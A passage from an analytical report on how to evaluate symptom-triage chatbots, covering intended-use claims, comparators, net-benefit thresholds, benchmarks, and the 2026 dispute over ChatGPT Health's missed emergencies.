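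Other differences favour the chatbot. The kidney alert interrupted doctors who had not asked for it, whereas a chatbot's users have a question they want answered. All the patients in the kidney trial were already receiving hospital care, so the alert could add little. Someone who would otherwise get no advice may have much more to gain. A chatbot can also ask a follow-up question when a description is unclear, while the system in Thailand could only accept or reject a photograph.

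That flexibility makes a chatbot harder to validate. A hospital that gets too many sepsis alerts can raise the alert threshold and use its own records to work out how many cases the new threshold will miss. Free text has no such threshold to adjust, and a developer who changes the model's instructions to make it less alarming about chest pain may also change what it tells people about headaches, and would have to test both again.

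## Stating what the tool is for, what it is compared with and which errors matter

A developer who changes a chatbot can work out what to retest only if someone has written down what the chatbot was supposed to do. Regulators call this written description the intended use or intended purpose. The MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, advises in *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023) that the description is probably inappropriate if the manufacturer cannot gather clinical evidence that the product performs as described.

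The announcement of Health in ChatGPT would fail this check. In it, OpenAI promises to "help you better understand and navigate your health", which no result could disprove because it doesn't specify the kind of advice, the group of patients or the amount of help. Perhaps nobody should expect more of advertising copy. In January 2026 OpenAI had described the product's limits more clearly, saying it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But that wording does not exclude triage, where a wrong answer can do the most harm in the shortest time.

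### A claim that can be tested

MHRA asks manufacturers to specify what the software does and what the user should do with the result, which patients it is for, who operates it, and in what environment. It also asks them to list exclusions, because it otherwise assumes the widest possible population. MHRA's example improves on "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes" by specifying early retinopathy in adults aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes, examined by trained optometrists on named scanners, with at least 97% sensitivity and 88% specificity.

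A symptom-triage chatbot that "helps you understand your health" could get the same treatment. The details here are invented:

> Version 3.1 of the chatbot, with a fixed model and fixed instructions, advises adults aged 18 to 75 in England about a new physical symptom of their own. They type in English on a phone, at home, without a clinician's help. The chatbot asks up to ten questions and then tells them to do one of four things: call an ambulance, go to an emergency department today, see a GP within a week, or manage the symptom at home. Users are expected to follow this advice. The chatbot does not advise on pregnancy, mental health crises or symptoms during cancer treatment, and refers users with those concerns to a nurse telephone line. It recommends emergency care to at least 90% of users who need it and to at most 20% of those who do not, and it misses no more emergencies than the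 nurse line does.

Each part of the claim determines part of the study. A test in which doctors enter the symptoms, like Babylon's, would not count, because users type at home without help. Researchers also need a rule for replies that contain several dispositions, since the chatbot must end with one. Hua and colleagues, for example, code each reply as a single action.

Researchers should also test the exclusions. In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on products built on language models, and its *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* summarises the discussion, which is not official policy. Participants considered disclaimers insufficient and wanted technical guardrails against use outside the stated purpose. But they also warned that people who run into a guardrail may turn to a general-purpose chatbot that has none. The test should therefore include some pregnant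 users, to see whether the chatbot refers them and whether they then call the nurse line.

A product that explains blood tests and suggests treatments needs a separate claim for each function. The MHRA gives the example of a manufacturer that bundles predictions of sepsis and cardiac arrest into one "triage" product. Evidence for only some of the predictions is not enough, because the product's claim covers all of them.

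The version matters because one brand name can cover several models. In July 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Instant to free users and GPT-5.6 Sol to paying ones, both under the name ChatGPT. The model behind a name can also change over time, as *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* notes. CHART, a reporting checklist for studies of chatbot health advice, therefore includes the model and the date, along with the audience, the comparator and the definition of success.

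The software around the model needs to be specified as well as the exact model, because it can greatly change the results. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a system that selects a telephone-triage guideline for the patient's complaint and makes a language model work through the guideline's questions. The system chose the right disposition in 95% of cases, compared with 47% for the unassisted model, and over-triage fell from 44% to 2%. Adding rules does not always help. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two triage tools on 10,030 emergency cases from hospital records. The tool with added rules assigned the correct urgency level in 42.8% of cases, compared with 57.5% for the tool without them.

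### The choice of comparator

The most ambitious comparator is a doctor. In a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* replies that medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement are a reason for caution. A doctor is the right comparator for people who would otherwise see one. In that comparison, the doctor should be able to examine the patient and order tests, since a doctor who can only read a written case is doing the chatbot's task instead of a doctor's usual work.

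A nurse on a telephone line is a closer match, because the nurse also has to decide what care the caller should seek without examining them. But nurses make mistakes. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) cites measured error rates for nurse triage across US emergency departments, and *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* notes that how well nurses decide by telephone varies between settings. Researchers should therefore grade the nurses and the chatbot against the same independent standard.

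For many people the alternative is a web search. In the Oxford trial, the comparison group could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine, their own experience or the National Health Service website, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search tools identified the condition more than 40% of the time, compared with 35% for chatbot users. The models in that trial, including GPT-4o, are now old. Search engines now often show an AI-written answer above the links, so a new trial would have to record who read one.

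Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, argue for comparing these tools with users' own judgement, because even a good tool adds little if people already decide well, and a mediocre one may help if they don't. In the 19 studies they reviewed, laypeople chose the right level of care in 47% to 62% of cases, and language models up to GPT-4 did so in 58% to 76%. The models' advantage came from cases that needed an ordinary appointment. Laypeople and models recognised similar shares of emergencies (68% and 67%), and laypeople were better at recognising when no care was needed (36% against 11%).

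A tool that is more accurate than its users may still not improve their decisions. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from March 2024 in which 600 people judged a case before and after reading advice. Their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with advice from the symptom app Ada, but stayed at about 54% with advice from ChatGPT.

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues for comparing chatbots with no care at all. He says in Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the advice is "substantially better than nothing" because care is expensive and hard to get. That comparison is reasonable for someone who cannot afford a visit, but poor for someone who connects hospital records to ChatGPT, since that person has evidently been seeing doctors.

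Whether a chatbot appears to help or harm can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose 2,000 people have an emergency and a chatbot recognises 90% of them, or 1,800. If people on their own recognise 68%, as in the review, the chatbot recognises about 440 more. If a nurse line would have recognised 94% (an invented figure), the chatbot recognises 80 fewer. The chatbot should be compared with whatever its intended users would otherwise do. For a public chatbot that varies, so researchers should ask participants what they would have done and report the results separately for people with and without easy access to care.

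### Weighing missed emergencies against needless visits

Suppose 100,000 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot and 2% of them, or 2,000, have an emergency. Tool A, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, misses 200 emergencies and sends 9,800 people to hospital needlessly. Tool B, with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, misses 100 emergencies and sends 14,700 people to hospital needlessly. B therefore finds 100 more emergencies but causes 4,900 more needless visits, or 49 for each extra emergency found.

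Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless visit. *Net benefit*, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, makes this judgement explicit:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

N is the number of conversations, TP (true positives) is the number of emergencies sent to hospital, and FP (false positives) is the number of people sent there needlessly. The threshold p is the lowest risk of an emergency at which one would send a person to hospital. Someone who sets it at 2% accepts up to 49 needless visits for each emergency found, and so treats a missed emergency as 49 times as bad as a needless visit. The factor p/(1 − p) is then 1/49, so each needless visit cancels 1/49 of a found emergency.

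The table gives the net benefit per 100,000 conversations.

| Policy | Emergencies missed | Needless visits | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 200 | 9,800 | 1,701 | 1,600 | 1,284 |
| Tool B | 100 | 14,700 | 1,752 | 1,600 | 1,126 |
| Send everyone | 0 | 98,000 | 1,010 | 0 | −3,158 |
| Send nobody | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit is emergencies found, so at p = 1%, using tool B is worth as much as finding 1,752 emergencies with no needless visits. Tool B is better than A below a threshold of 2% and worse above it. Sending everyone to hospital is better than using either tool only below about 0.12%, where one would accept more than 800 needless visits to find one more emergency. Above about 15.5%, sending nobody would be better. A real evaluation should add a row to the table for the comparator, such as the nurse line.

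No study of accuracy can determine p, because p expresses a preference. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that it varies between clinicians and between patients. It should be lower for a suspected stroke, where prompt treatment does a lot of good, than for a possible broken finger. It also depends on access to care, because a needless visit is a much greater burden for someone who loses a day's pay and receives a large bill than for someone who lives near a free hospital.

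*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) deals with the disagreement by calculating net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds. If clinicians and patients all put p between 0.5% and 1.5%, they can disagree about the exact figure and still choose B. If their answers run from 1% to 5%, more data on accuracy won't settle the choice, and someone has to decide whose preference counts.

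The choice also depends on who uses the tool. A and B tie at a threshold of 2% because 2% of these users have an emergency and B gains as many points of sensitivity as it loses in specificity. In a wellness app where only 0.5% of users have an emergency, B would find 25 more emergencies than A and lead to 4,975 more needless visits. The tie would move to a threshold of 0.5%, so someone with a threshold of 1% would now prefer A to B.

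Net benefit treats all missed emergencies as equally bad, and the table assumes that everyone follows the advice. The ranking stays the same if people ignore both tools equally often, but they may trust a tool less if it often raises false alarms. At p = 1%, B loses its lead if its users follow advice to go to hospital about 3% less often than A's users do. Researchers can detect this small difference only by studying users as well as answers.

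### Setting the thresholds before the test

Someone who has already seen the results for A and B can write a rule that favours either. If a tool must find 92% of emergencies, B passes and A fails. If a tool may send in at most 12% of users, A passes with 11.6% and B fails with 16.6%. Both rules sound reasonable, so the rule has to be chosen before anyone sees the results.

Researchers seldom do this for diagnostic tests. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, cite a review of 126 accuracy studies in which only 12% tested a hypothesis related to their aim and 11% justified their sample size. Without a hypothesis, researchers can present almost any result as encouraging. Korevaar and colleagues propose that researchers first work out what happens to patients after each kind of error, and then set minimum acceptable values for sensitivity and specificity.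 The lower ends of the confidence intervals for both must meet those minimums.

In one example, researchers wanted rules to identify which children with a sore throat have a bacterial infection. They expected 35 of every 100 children to have one and wanted doctors to prescribe antibiotics to no more than 40. With a sensitivity of 85%, about 30 of those 35 children would get antibiotics. That left room for 10 unjustified prescriptions among the other 65 children, which meant a specificity of about 85%. One rule scored above 85% on both measures, but its confidence intervals extended below that, and the researchers concluded that none of the rules was accurate enough. They could easily have recommended the best rule if they had not set a threshold.

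By the same standard, tool A would fail the invented claim's minimum sensitivity of 90%. It found exactly 90% of 2,000 emergencies, so the lower end of its confidence interval is just under 89%. Vickers and colleagues would instead generally choose the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant, much as a commuter takes the bus that has been faster on average. That makes sense for choosing between two acceptable tools, but the stricter rule is safer for deciding whether to release a tool at all, because a mistake would harm the public. The minimums should still reflect the chosen threshold, p. A health service with a threshold of 5% prefers tool A, so it should accept a lower sensitivity and demand a higher specificity.

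The minimums also determine how large the study must be. Researchers using Korevaar and colleagues' method need about 240 emergencies to show that a tool with a true sensitivity of 95% exceeds 90%. If 2% of conversations are emergencies, the study needs about 12,000 consecutive conversations.

A tool's overall sensitivity can hide a dangerously high miss rate in one group of patients. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 emergencies are strokes and other acute neurological conditions, and tool B misses 60 of them but only 40 of the other 1,800. Its overall sensitivity is still 95%, but it misses 30% of the neurological emergencies. The better of the two tools that Heerschap and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern, under-triaging 13.1% of all cases but 26.3% of those with acute neurological complaints. It also rated 67.1% of patients at the highest level of urgency as less urgent than they were,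 nearly always by one level.

The overall under-triage rate also looks better when many of the cases are mild, because a patient who needs no care cannot be under-triaged. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases and 8.0% of high-risk ones. The high-risk figure is based on only 4 of 50 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Setting a minimum standard for a subgroup is of little use unless the study includes enough people from it, so researchers will have to recruit extra cases of rare emergencies.

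McKinney and colleagues recommend planning separate analyses by age, sex, race and ethnicity before the study begins. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* cites research in which models over-triaged marginalised groups even though the clinical details were the same. An acceptable average for the whole population could therefore hide needless hospital visits and bills among people who may be least able to pay.

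## Testing the model alone, with exam questions, written cases and simulated patients

A developer who has written down the claim and its thresholds can start with tests that involve no patients. These range from exam questions that can be run in an afternoon to simulated consultations that need actors, practising doctors and a panel of specialists to judge the results.

### Exam questions

Each MedQA question describes a patient in a paragraph and offers a short list of answers, and a model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% in 2022, and OpenAI's o1-preview reached about 96% two years later. Such a high score shows that a model can recall and apply much of textbook medicine, but scores in this range no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Clinicians who rechecked the test questions for Google in 2024 judged about 7% unfit because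 information was missing, the official answer was wrong or more than one answer was defensible. A model that scores far above 93% may be reproducing some of the answer key's mistakes.

A model may have seen the test questions during training. McKinney and colleagues warn that public benchmarks can end up in training data, which is known as contamination, and that published case reports carry a similar risk. Developers seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders usually can't rule out contamination. The best protection is to write new questions and keep them private.

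The writer of an exam question, even a new one, has already picked out the facts that matter, put them in medical language and guaranteed that one of the listed answers is right. Someone with a stomach ache at home has done none of this, so the model has to do much more of the work itself.

### Conversations scored against a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is closer to how people use chatbots. It consists of 5,000 conversations, many of which a model generated from situations physicians described. The model under test writes the next reply, and a second model checks it against criteria physicians wrote for that conversation. Each criterion adds points or, for harmful content, subtracts them, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available. At release, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o scored 32%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, o3 scored 32%,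 and GPT-5 scored 46% in August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench.

Models have more room for improvement on these benchmarks than on MedQA, and the scoring also covers skills that an exam doesn't test, such as using plain language and asking for missing information. But a total score can hide the most important error. Suppose the rubric for a conversation about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, and 5 each for asking about breathing, explaining possible causes and using plain words. A reply that omits only the ambulance scores 15 out of 25, or 60%. A plainly worded reply that says only "call an ambulance now" also scores 60%. Anyone using such a benchmark to judge safety should check the results on emergency criteria separately.

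The model used as a judge can also be wrong. Heerschap and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score the output of the two triage tools described earlier on 40 written cases, then compared its scores with those of two critical care doctors. The model and the doctors rated the same tool higher overall, but their scores for individual cases were only weakly correlated, averaging about 0.19, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The doctors gave the better tool an average of 5.75 out of 6, so their scores had little room to vary, and the low correlation may exaggerate the disagreement. A model judge of this quality can help a developer choose between two versions of a tool, but nobody should rely on it to find individual dangerous replies.

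McKinney and colleagues recommend using a judge model from a different family than the model under test, because models can strongly favour their own family's output. They also recommend having people check a sample of the judge's decisions. Simpler automatic measures can be worse than a model judge. In Heerschap and colleagues' study, a standard readability formula gave a better score to the tool that both doctors and laypeople had rated as less clear.

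### Blinded ratings by clinicians

Clinicians can rate answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, used this method to test a chatbot that explains continuous glucose monitor readings to people with diabetes. Six senior UK clinicians answered 144 questions about 12 cases, and so did the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1 with a library of guidelines. Three clinicians then rated each answer on a five-point scale. The chatbot averaged 4.37 and the clinicians 3.58. The difference was largest for empathy, at about one point. The chatbot's answers were longer, but their length did not explain the overall difference.

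This is decent evidence that the chatbot writes good explanations, but weaker evidence that it is better than a diabetes clinic, where a clinician can ask questions and notice that a patient has not understood. The study is also too small to provide much evidence about rare harm. Raters raised a major safety concern in 3 of 432 ratings of the chatbot's answers and in 3 ratings of the clinicians' answers, but an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers would probably not have appeared among 144.

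Clinicians can also misjudge how patients will react to an answer. Heerschap and colleagues asked two laypeople to rate the same conversations as the doctors, and the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated. The doctors rated users' likely trust in one tool at about 4.6 out of 6, and the laypeople rated it at 3.7.

### Complaints that arrive a piece at a time

Most written cases start too late. In a vignette that begins "23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes, nausea and thirst", somebody has already found out about the diabetes. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) call the distance between a patient's first words and a usable description of the problem the preformulation gap. One of their four test cases opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient mentions insulin, a skipped injection and strange breathing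 only later. Together, these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

One study tested three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on four cases. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the models began by asking about long-term illness or regular medicines. Adding a short instruction to ask first and advise later reduced the 9 to zero, but only one of the three models then asked about illness or medicines in its first reply. The models did best when the patient opened with "chest hurt", which sounds alarming. Four cases are enough to show that the problem exists but too few to show how common it is.

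CARE-Bench, the benchmark by Hua and colleagues that supplied the dizziness example, measures the same problem on a larger scale. It contains 500 cases based on real or simulated consultations and reveals each one in up to three steps. At each step, the right action is to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, an ordinary appointment or urgent care. Eleven models, given only the patient's words, chose correctly in 33% to 52% of the test rounds. With a brief instruction to be safe and action-oriented, they reached 46% to 64%. When the right action was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19% of the time, or 34% with the instruction, and mostly recommended an appointment instead.

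The instruction also shifted errors from one kind to another. With it, GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the cases that needed urgent care, the lowest rate of any model, but it recommended professional care in 57% of the rounds where the patient needed self-care or a question. These figures depend on GPT-5.5, which helped write the cases and sorted the replies into the four categories. Two reviewers who checked 120 of its classifications agreed with 95% and 85% of them. A doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee settled doubtful cases, so the reference answers are less authoritative than those of a panel of experienced clinicians would be.

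A longer conversation does not necessarily help a model judge urgency. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, six models read conversations between a nurse and a patient that grew longer at each step. Agreement with the correct urgency level, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was as high as 0.70 when models saw the completed hospital record. When each model chose when to decide during 50 of the conversations, the best reached 0.30, while three clinicians reached about 0.9. The models seemed to settle on an answer from the opening complaint. A model had generated these 50 conversations, and they may have made the urgency clearer than usual, since clinicians rarely agree so closely about real patients.

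In all these tests the patient's lines are fixed in advance, so the model gets the decisive fact whether or not it asks for it. Using a second model as the patient can avoid this. In extra runs of the vomiting case and one other, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash play the patient and reveal only what the tested model asked about. Thousands of such consultations can run overnight. But a simulated patient usually knows its own history, answers honestly and reads every message to the end. McKinney and colleagues say that simulated users typically need to be validated themselves. In the Oxford trial, neither benchmarks nor simulated users predicted how people would fare with the same models.

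### Patients played by actors

Medical schools examine students by having them interview an actor playing a patient, while an examiner scores the interview. Google has used this format to test AMIE, a research system built for medical conversation. In the first large study, published in *Nature* in 2025, AMIE and 20 primary care doctors held text consultations with actors on 159 scenarios. AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the doctors, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures.

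*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) extended the test from diagnosis to treatment. AMIE and 21 primary care doctors each saw actors in 100 scenarios of three visits, with symptoms changing and test results coming back between visits. Three specialists rated each plan without knowing who had written it. They judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate after 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for the doctors, and its treatment recommendations precise enough in 96%, compared with 62%. By the third visit, 98% of AMIE's plans and 89% of the doctors' were free of significant errors. On a separate test about medicines, neither AMIE nor the doctors scored above 75%, even with reference material.

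Unlike in a written case, the system has to ask an actor for the information it needs, and it can be compared with doctors working under the same conditions. Those conditions suited AMIE, however. Everyone typed, though doctors normally see or hear their patients. The scenarios followed UK guidelines, which AMIE was designed to search and cite, and some of the scores measured agreement with those guidelines. The doctors, who worked in Canada and India, could also consult the guidelines but did not use them every day. The actors' scripts also had definite answers, while real patients bring other illnesses, old records and problems that are never diagnosed.

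Liévin and colleagues say that AMIE is not ready for clinical care. Their results show that a system can conduct a competent consultation with a cooperative patient, which is a good reason to run a supervised study in a clinic, as Google has done.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies

The best-known test of a consumer product in 2026 used written cases, and the argument about it shows how much a result can depend on how researchers ask the question and score the answer. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health between 9 and 11 January, within days of its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood results. They ran each of the 60 resulting cases in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants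 differed in the patient's race and sex, in whether the patient had trouble getting care, and in whether someone had offered false reassurance or a false alarm.

The prompt made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. It had to choose even if it would normally have asked a question first. Three physicians on the research team had set the correct answers, using published guidelines.

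In the emergency cases, 33 of 64 responses chose C instead of D, an under-triage rate of 51.6%. ChatGPT Health also advised 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it never sent them to an emergency department. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release from the researchers' institution, reported that the tool had under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care.

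The 64 responses came from four vignettes, a detail given in the paper but not in the press release. Two described the same asthma attack, with and without findings, and two described the same case of diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. A referee had raised this before publication, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. Ramaswamy and colleagues conceded that the sample was small but answered that the failures were "not ambiguous" and could cause real harm. They added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses to these cases.

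OpenAI objected to the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. According to Digital Health Insights, the Mount Sinai researchers acknowledged this but pointed out that their cases were standardised and clearly written. In the paper, they argue that a tool that misses emergencies under those conditions is unlikely to do better with the incomplete descriptions real users give.

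Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the method itself in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variants, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used both the original wording and a rewrite in a patient's own words that kept every fact. For each version, they asked for either a letter or an ordinary written reply, and two models converted the written replies into letters. Accuracy in the table is the share of answers within the range that the original physicians accepted.

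| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter (the original prompt) | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Whether the models answered with a letter or wrote a reply made little difference to overall accuracy with the original wording, but changed it by several points with the patient's wording. With both wordings, it made a large difference to under-triage of emergencies. For the same patient message, the under-triage rate was 21% when the models had to give a letter and 50% when they wrote a reply.

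The written replies to the ketoacidosis case without blood results show why. The models said that it looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or no meter was available. The scale has no letter for "today". The judging models had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they mostly coded this advice as C, the letter for a visit within 24 to 48 hours. All the free-text misses were Cs. When the models had to pick a letter for the same message, they chose D in all 12 runs.

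Letting models answer in free text can also raise their scores. In an earlier experiment with their own version of the asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran each model 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care only 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models got it right in both formats. Across all 17 cases in that experiment, plain messages with free-text answers scored 6.4 points higher than the exam-style prompt. But a model had written those cases, some were more severe than the originals, and the researchers had changed the instructions and the answer format together. The second experiment provides better evidence because it changed one thing at a time.

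Free text therefore helps when a model would recommend emergency care in its own words but picks a less urgent option if forced to choose a letter, but it hurts when a judge has to assign the model's conditional advice to one category. About 60% of the free-text replies made going to hospital depend on something the model did not yet know. In real use the patient would supply that information and the advice would change, but none of the four formats allowed a second message.

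Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution that some of the difference may reflect a real change in the advice, because the models wrote a new response in each format. They tested models through a programming interface, not ChatGPT Health. They also ran only one variant of each vignette, although some models' answers change with the variant. In their first experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 chose emergency care for the original symptoms-only asthma case in 7 of the 16 variants.

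One of the original results holds up well. On the asthma case with clinical findings, all six models chose D in every run of the original prompt. ChatGPT Health, which then ran on the small model GPT-5-mini, chose C in 13 of 16 variants. The prompt was the same, so its format cannot explain the difference. ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor breathing, but then discounted it. The result is less certain for the symptoms-only version, where most of the six models also chose C. A physician who audited the replication did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer for someone still able to speak in full sentences.

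### Why 64 responses to four vignettes are not 64 observations

If changing the patient's race or adding a remark from a friend rarely alters the model's answer, then running one vignette in 16 variants produces responses that mostly repeat each other. They give a good estimate of how the model handles that case but almost no information about other cases, much as measuring one person's blood pressure 16 times reveals almost nothing about the rest of the town. The referee made the same point about the whole study, writing that a model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations do not affect its output.

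ChatGPT Health's responses to the same vignette tended to agree. It under-triaged asthma with symptoms only in 15 of 16 responses, asthma with findings in 13, ketoacidosis with findings in 5, and ketoacidosis with symptoms only in none. If the 64 responses had been independent, there would have been about 8 under-triage errors for each vignette.

Statisticians measure this kind of clustering with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if responses to the same vignette are no more alike than responses to different ones, and 1 if they are identical. With m responses per vignette, the number of independent observations that the data are worth is roughly:

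Effective sample size = total responses / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For the four vignettes, ρ is about 0.62. With 16 responses per vignette (m = 16), the divisor is about 10.3, so the 64 responses give about as much information as six independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for the under-triage rate is about 20% to 82% with six responses, compared with about 40% to 63% if all 64 are treated as independent. Even the wider interval overstates the precision, because the four vignettes describe only two illnesses and the formula works poorly with so few groups.

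No formula can correct for the choice of cases. If the researchers had counted their four textbook emergencies with the others, the miss rate would have been 33 of 192, or 17%, instead of 52%. Neither rate is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users, because the researchers didn't draw the cases from those users.

Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for the clustering when they tested whether race, sex or a friend's remark changed the advice. The design suits that test because each vignette serves as its own control. In borderline cases, a remark from a friend or relative changed the advice, from 3% of responses to 13%. But the abstract gives the 52% without an interval and doesn't mention the four vignettes. The study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues has a milder form of the same problem. Its main statistical tests treat each pairing of a model with a vignette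 as independent, although the models share the vignettes and the vignettes come in pairs, so its P values are probably too small.

A study therefore needs about 240 different emergencies to show a sensitivity above 90%. Fifteen emergencies in 16 variants each would also produce 240 responses, but would not be nearly enough.

A sound report gives the number of distinct cases at each level of urgency and the result for each case. Besides the model and date that the CHART checklist asks for, it prints the prompt and says who set the correct answers and how often they disagreed. If the answers are in free text, it gives the rule for scoring conditional advice and the agreement between judges. Fraile Navarro and colleagues would also have researchers test more than one format, keep symptoms-only cases separate from those with test results, and let the model ask questions to which the researchers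 have scripted the answers. The main result of the ChatGPT Health study could have read:

In a test from 9 to 11 January 2026, ChatGPT Health, running on GPT-5-mini, had to choose one of four levels of care for each case. It chose a visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department in 28 of 32 responses to two versions of one asthma case, and in 5 of 32 responses to two versions of one case of diabetic ketoacidosis. In a later test, it made no such error in 128 responses to four textbook emergencies.

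That would have attracted less attention than "more than half", but it would have shown OpenAI what to fix and other researchers what to test next.

### Rejecting unsafe tools and re-testing new versions

A bad result on written cases can be enough to stop a release, even though a good one doesn't show how the model will perform with real users. For example, Ramaswamy and colleagues found a fault in ChatGPT Health's suicide safeguard, a banner that directs users to a crisis line. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal blood results. Normal blood results should not switch off a suicide warning, so this one clear example is enough to justify a repair, even though the cases were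 few and artificial.

Rejecting a bad tool also takes far fewer cases than approving a good one. Suppose a developer writes 30 different emergency cases and rejects any version that misses five or more. This rule rejects a version about 97% of the time if its true miss rate is 30%, and less than 2% of the time if its true miss rate is 5%. Thirty cases are enough to catch a very unsafe version before anyone recruits a patient, but a version that passes could still miss 10% of emergencies.

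Researchers can then run the same cases on every later version, whereas trials with patients could not keep up with the current pace of releases. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected their 960 responses in three days, and they plan to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health. Using identical cases also prevents chance differences in case selection from affecting the comparison between versions, so it can reveal a new fault even if the overall error rate means little. These comparisons require fixed versions, but Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues accessed OpenAI's model through the label "chat-latest", which does not guarantee one.

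Test cases become less informative once a model has trained on them or been adjusted to pass them. Ramaswamy and colleagues published all their vignettes, which made the replication possible, but future models may train on them. To limit this risk, CARE-Bench publishes half of its test cases and releases the other half only to researchers who agree not to pass them on. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a chatbot until it passes the same 30 emergencies has the same problem even if the cases were never published, and needs a second set that the people making the adjustments never see.

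## Testing the model with members of the public

Hidden test cases stop a developer from tuning a chatbot to the test, but someone still has to type in the symptoms and decide what to do with the reply. In most studies, a researcher enters the symptoms. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* traces this practice to a 2015 study of symptom-checking apps, in which a researcher entered 45 cases from textbooks and other medical sources. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave the task to 1,298 members of the public instead.

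### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each case. The scenarios included unimportant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

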